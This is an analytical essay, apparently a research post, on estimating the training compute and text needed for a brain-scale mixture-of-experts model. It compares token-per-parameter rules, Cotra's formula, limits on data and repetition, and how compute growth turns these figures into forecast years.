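| Total parameters, one per synapse | 250 trillion |
| Active parameters, at 1/32 of the total | 8 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter (40 × 6 × 1.5) | About 350 |
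| Training tokens | 2.7×10¹⁵ |
| Training computation | 2×10²⁹ FLOP |

The 40 is Meta's ratio of tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B. Nesov multiplies it by 6 because he reads the results of Abnar and colleagues as showing that a model that uses 1/32 of its parameters at a time needs six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. He multiplies by another 1.5 because Meta's experiments suggested that the best ratio grows by about half for every thousandfold increase in compute.

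The standard formula gives 1.3×10²⁹ FLOP for these inputs, about a third less than Nesov's figure. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the three multipliers.

The factor of 1.5 could easily be too low. Between Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio doubled while compute rose only 65-fold. If the ratio kept doubling at that pace up to 10²⁹ FLOP, the multiplier would be nearly 4. But the two teams trained on different text, so it is reasonable for Nesov to follow the trend within Meta's own experiments.

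### Is the factor of six right?

Abnar and colleagues report that, for a fixed training budget, the best number of active parameters falls as the router selects a smaller share of experts. Nesov took his factor of six from a graph of this result, and the number doesn't appear in the paper's text.

Small errors in reading the best active parameter count from such a graph cause larger errors in the ratio of tokens to active parameters. With compute fixed, halving the active parameters allows twice as many tokens, which quadruples the ratio. The ratio therefore rises sixfold if the best active count falls by a factor of 2.4, but only twofold if it falls by a factor of 1.4.

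As a check, the table uses fitted scaling laws to compare the best mixture-of-experts model with the best dense model trained with the same compute. It shows the mixture-of-experts model's training tokens per active parameter as a multiple of the dense model's.

| Basis | Training budget (FLOP) | 1 expert in 8 selected | 1 expert in 32 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's reading of the graph | Up to 10²¹ | 3 | 6 |
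| Abnar and colleagues' fitted formula | 10²⁰ | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Abnar and colleagues' fitted formula | 10²¹ | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Law of Ludziejewski and colleagues | 10²⁰ | 2.9 | 6.4 |

The law that Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted to separate experiments agrees closely with Nesov. Abnar and colleagues' own formula gives a much lower factor, which shrinks as the compute budget grows. But they write that the best active parameter count falls more steeply at larger budgets, which would make the factor grow. The formula also worked poorly when applied to a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, so the graph probably reflects their measurements better.

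The law that Sarkar and colleagues fitted also supports a factor of about six, though for a change from half the parameters active to 2 per cent. This support is weaker than it looks because, at 10²⁰ FLOP, the law implies more than 1,000 tokens per active parameter for the sparser model, while the runs used to fit it had between 11 and 70.

Very small models show the same tendency. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), mixtures of experts with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models when both were trained on 20 tokens per active parameter. They did better with 20 times as much text, or about 400 tokens per parameter. With 20 million active parameters, five times as much text was enough. The researchers think total training compute mattered as well as the number of active parameters, so the experiment doesn't establish a ratio of tokens to active parameters for larger models.

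A factor of six is therefore well supported at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but Nesov uses it at a billion times that budget, where nobody has measured it. If the true factor were two, his model would need about 120 tokens per active parameter and a third as much training compute.

### Three rules for three models

When 1/32 of the parameters are active, 350 tokens per active parameter equals about 11 tokens per total parameter. Although Nesov states his rule in terms of active parameters, it is much closer to 20 tokens per total parameter than to 20 per active parameter.

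The next table applies all three rules to the three models from the previous section, each matched to 10¹⁴ synapses. Nesov's factor of six applies only to mixtures of experts, so the dense model uses 60 tokens per parameter in the middle row.

| Rule | Dense | Total-matched | Active-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per active parameter | 2,000 trillion tokens, 1.2×10³⁰ FLOP | 63 trillion tokens, 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP | 2,000 trillion tokens, 1.2×10³⁰ FLOP |
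| 350 per active parameter (60 if dense) | 6,000 trillion tokens, 3.6×10³⁰ FLOP | 1,100 trillion tokens, 2.1×10²⁸ FLOP | 35,000 trillion tokens, 2.1×10³¹ FLOP |
| 20 tokens per total parameter | 2,000 trillion tokens, 1.2×10³⁰ FLOP | 2,000 trillion tokens, 3.8×10²⁸ FLOP | 64,000 trillion tokens, 3.8×10³¹ FLOP |

The highest figure, 3.8×10³¹ FLOP, is about 33,000 times the lowest, 1.2×10²⁷, because three factors of 32 multiply together. The active-matched model has 32 times as many active parameters as the total-matched one, so each token takes 32 times as much computation. Any rule that sets training data in proportion to model size also gives it 32 times as many tokens. Counting tokens per total parameter instead of per active parameter multiplies the number of tokens by another 32 for either model.

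The lowest figure is the hardest to defend because it applies a ratio measured on dense models to a mixture of experts, and the experiments above suggest that mixtures need more tokens per active parameter. Its main support is a theoretical argument by Zoubeirou a Mayaki that the best training plan ties the amount of data to active parameters. But the theory doesn't determine how many tokens each active parameter needs, so it is as compatible with 350 as with 20. It also implies that data should grow faster than active parameters, which would make the ratio rise with model size.

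Nakamura and colleagues found that their models reasoned worse when they had too many total parameters for their training data, which supports counting total parameters. The best ratio of training data to total parameters also depended on how many experts ran on each token, so a single ratio may not suit every design.

A forecaster can narrow the range even without a settled ratio. The two higher rules for training data differ by a factor of only 1.8 for either mixture-of-experts model. Under both rules, the active-matched model takes about 1,000 times as much training compute as the total-matched one, so the choice between matching synapses to active parameters and matching them to total parameters matters far more than the choice between these two rules.

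Under any of these rules, training compute grows with the square of model size, so raising the synapse count from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, the top of the usual range, would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

### Cotra's formula

Cotra's formula predates Chinchilla, and its data requirement grows more slowly than the parameter count. With her exponent of 0.8, a model with 32 times as many parameters needs 16 times as much data. If a mixture of experts has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, a forecaster who takes *P* to mean total parameters therefore gets 16 times the training computation of one who takes it to mean active parameters.

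The full spread is also narrower, at a quarter of the spread in the table. From the total-matched model with *P* as active parameters to the active-matched model with *P* as total parameters, *P* rises by a factor of 1,024 and the training data by a factor of 256. The second model also uses 32 times as much computation per token, so its training compute is about 8,200 times as large.

An exponent below one also means that larger models need fewer data points per parameter. Cotra's worked values give about 2.7 data points per parameter for the dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters, far below Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of 20. Later measurements point in the opposite direction from this part of her forecast.

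Cotra's horizon length more than accounts for the difference. The table of three rules treats every token as a complete data point, while her median horizons run from 32 subjective seconds to a subjective year. That range spans a factor of about a million, 30 times the entire spread in the table. For anyone who takes the long-horizon version seriously, horizon length is a much larger source of uncertainty than mixtures of experts.

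### Is there enough text?

Only the lowest figure in the table is close to the amount of text that developers already use. *Slowdown After 2028* gives the training sets of two 2025 models as 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. It puts all of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion tokens up to 2023, before filtering for quality.

Under Nesov's rule, the total-matched model needs more than four times as much data as Common Crawl contains, and the active-matched model needs almost 150 times as much. Nesov's own 250-trillion-parameter model needs 11 times as much data as Common Crawl. He concludes that natural text would run out even with many passes over the same data.

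Each complete pass is called an epoch. The usual scaling laws assume that the model sees each token once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. One correction for repetition, described in the same paper, makes the value of repeated tokens decay exponentially:

**Effective tokens = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))**

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *R\** is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The effective total can't exceed *U* × (1 + *R\**), however many epochs the developer adds.

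If *R\** is 15, 40 trillion unique tokens could never be worth more than 640 trillion, however many times they were repeated, and that is too few for the total-matched model under Nesov's rule. The 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl would be enough for that model after about five epochs, if all of them were good enough to use, but no number of epochs would be enough for the active-matched model.

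The value of repetition may also depend on model size. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a second epoch is worth nearly as much as fresh data. But with a fixed corpus, the number of epochs a model could tolerate fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. The decline disappeared when the unique data grew along with the model. They attribute this to the number of unique tokens per parameter, which determines how much less each extra epoch helps than fresh data.

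Under that explanation, the choice between the two counts matters again. With 240 trillion unique tokens, the total-matched model has 77 tokens per active parameter but only 2.4 per total parameter. Repeating data would probably work well at the first ratio and badly at the second.

Chai and Xiong also predict that a developer short of data should increase model size and epochs together. For example, a developer with a 25th of the ideal amount of text could train a model five times as large for five epochs, using the same total computation. This may be good engineering, but if a shortage of text makes the best model five times larger, its size no longer reflects the synapse count. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) calls such training data-bound, as opposed to compute-bound or model-bound.

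A commenter on Nesov's post suspects that very large training sets are already repetitive. Twenty explanations of the same equation may teach a model little more than ten do, so further epochs might lose their value sooner than small experiments suggest. Another commenter replies that even repetitive text adds examples of rare facts, which may appear only once in a hundred billion tokens. Nesov also mentions an experiment in which training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on all of it.

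Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, could add to the supply of training data. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or two FLOP per active parameter, compared with six to train on it. A generator the same size as the model being trained would raise total compute by a third if the developer kept everything it wrote, but would more than quadruple it if the developer kept one token in ten.

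*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a blog post, cites one project, BeyondWeb, that trained models 7.7 times faster by rephrasing web pages, and another that got about eight times as much from each token by filtering for quality. If an eightfold gain carried over to the total-matched model, its training data would fall from 1,100 trillion tokens to about 140 trillion, but nobody has shown that the gain does carry over. Rephrasing makes existing knowledge easier to learn, and a model this large may already have learned most of what its text contains.

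People learn from far less data than Nesov's model needs. Someone who read four words a second, Cotra's figure, for 16 hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion tokens in 20 years, less than a millionth of the model's requirement. Nesov notes that people blind from birth still develop human intelligence, so the brain can't depend mainly on the volume of external data. He infers that there must be a way to turn a little external data into much more training data.

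Another explanation, from a reply to his estimate, is that evolution has already done much of the training and built the results into the brain. Either way, the number of synapses is little help in estimating how much text a person needs. The token counts in the table are based on how current language models learn, and a better training method could reduce them without changing the size of the model.

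### From computation to years

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, cites estimates that the effective computation available for training grows 10.7-fold each year. Each year, developers get 3.6 times as much actual computation, and better algorithms make each FLOP about 3.0 times as useful. At that rate, effective computation grows by a factor of 32 in about a year and a half.

The conversion depends on growth continuing. Nesov expects spending on training to stop rising around 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If it does stop, actual computation would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. The table shows the delay at the current rate, at 1.4-fold growth with algorithms still improving threefold, and at 1.4-fold growth alone.

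| Difference in training computation | 10.7-fold a year | 4.2-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.5 years | 2.4 years | 10 years |
| 1,024 (32²) | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 21 years |
| 32,768 (32³) | 4.4 years | 7.2 years | 31 years |

The last column is too pessimistic if algorithms keep improving at all, but the middle one may be too optimistic. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if developers stopped adding computation and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. Others think falling profit margins on chips would keep growth in computation somewhat above 1.4-fold.

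Slower growth in training compute would make the choice of match much more important. Nesov calculates that a $140 billion training system in 2028 could provide about 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which would be enough to train the total-matched model under every rule in the table. The active-matched model would need 400 to 800 times that amount under the two higher rules. Reaching it would take less than three years if compute grew 10.7-fold a year, but 18 to 20 years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

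These conversions also assume that extra computation helps even without extra text. For the active-matched model, lack of data could cause a longer delay than lack of computation.

### Counting the same progress twice

Mixtures of experts are a form of algorithmic progress because they reach a given error with less computation, so the threefold yearly gain already includes some of their benefit. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists improvements to mixtures of experts among three techniques that helped DeepSeek-V3 match the best open models with a tenth of Llama 3's computation. It gives these techniques as an example of how models become about three times cheaper to develop each year.

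Cotra estimated the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, then reduced it to account for later progress. A forecaster who lowers the initial estimate because modern models are mixtures of experts, and then applies all the measured progress since 2020, counts the gain from mixtures of experts twice.

Only part of the difference in training compute between the dense and total-matched models carries this risk. Under Nesov's rule, the dense model takes about 175 times as much compute as the total-matched model. By the square-root rule, the total-matched model is equivalent to a dense model with about 18 trillion parameters, which would take 1.1×10²⁹ FLOP to train on 60 tokens per parameter. The total-matched model takes about 5.5 times less than that, and only this saving belongs to algorithmic progress. The remaining factor of 32 comes from assuming that a weaker model is enough to match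 the brain.

At threefold yearly progress, the computation required falls by a factor of about 730 between 2020 and 2026. A forecaster who starts from the total-matched mixture of experts has already included the factor of 5.5, and should therefore divide the estimate by about 130 instead of 730. Counting the 5.5 twice would make the forecast date about nine months too early at the current growth rate.
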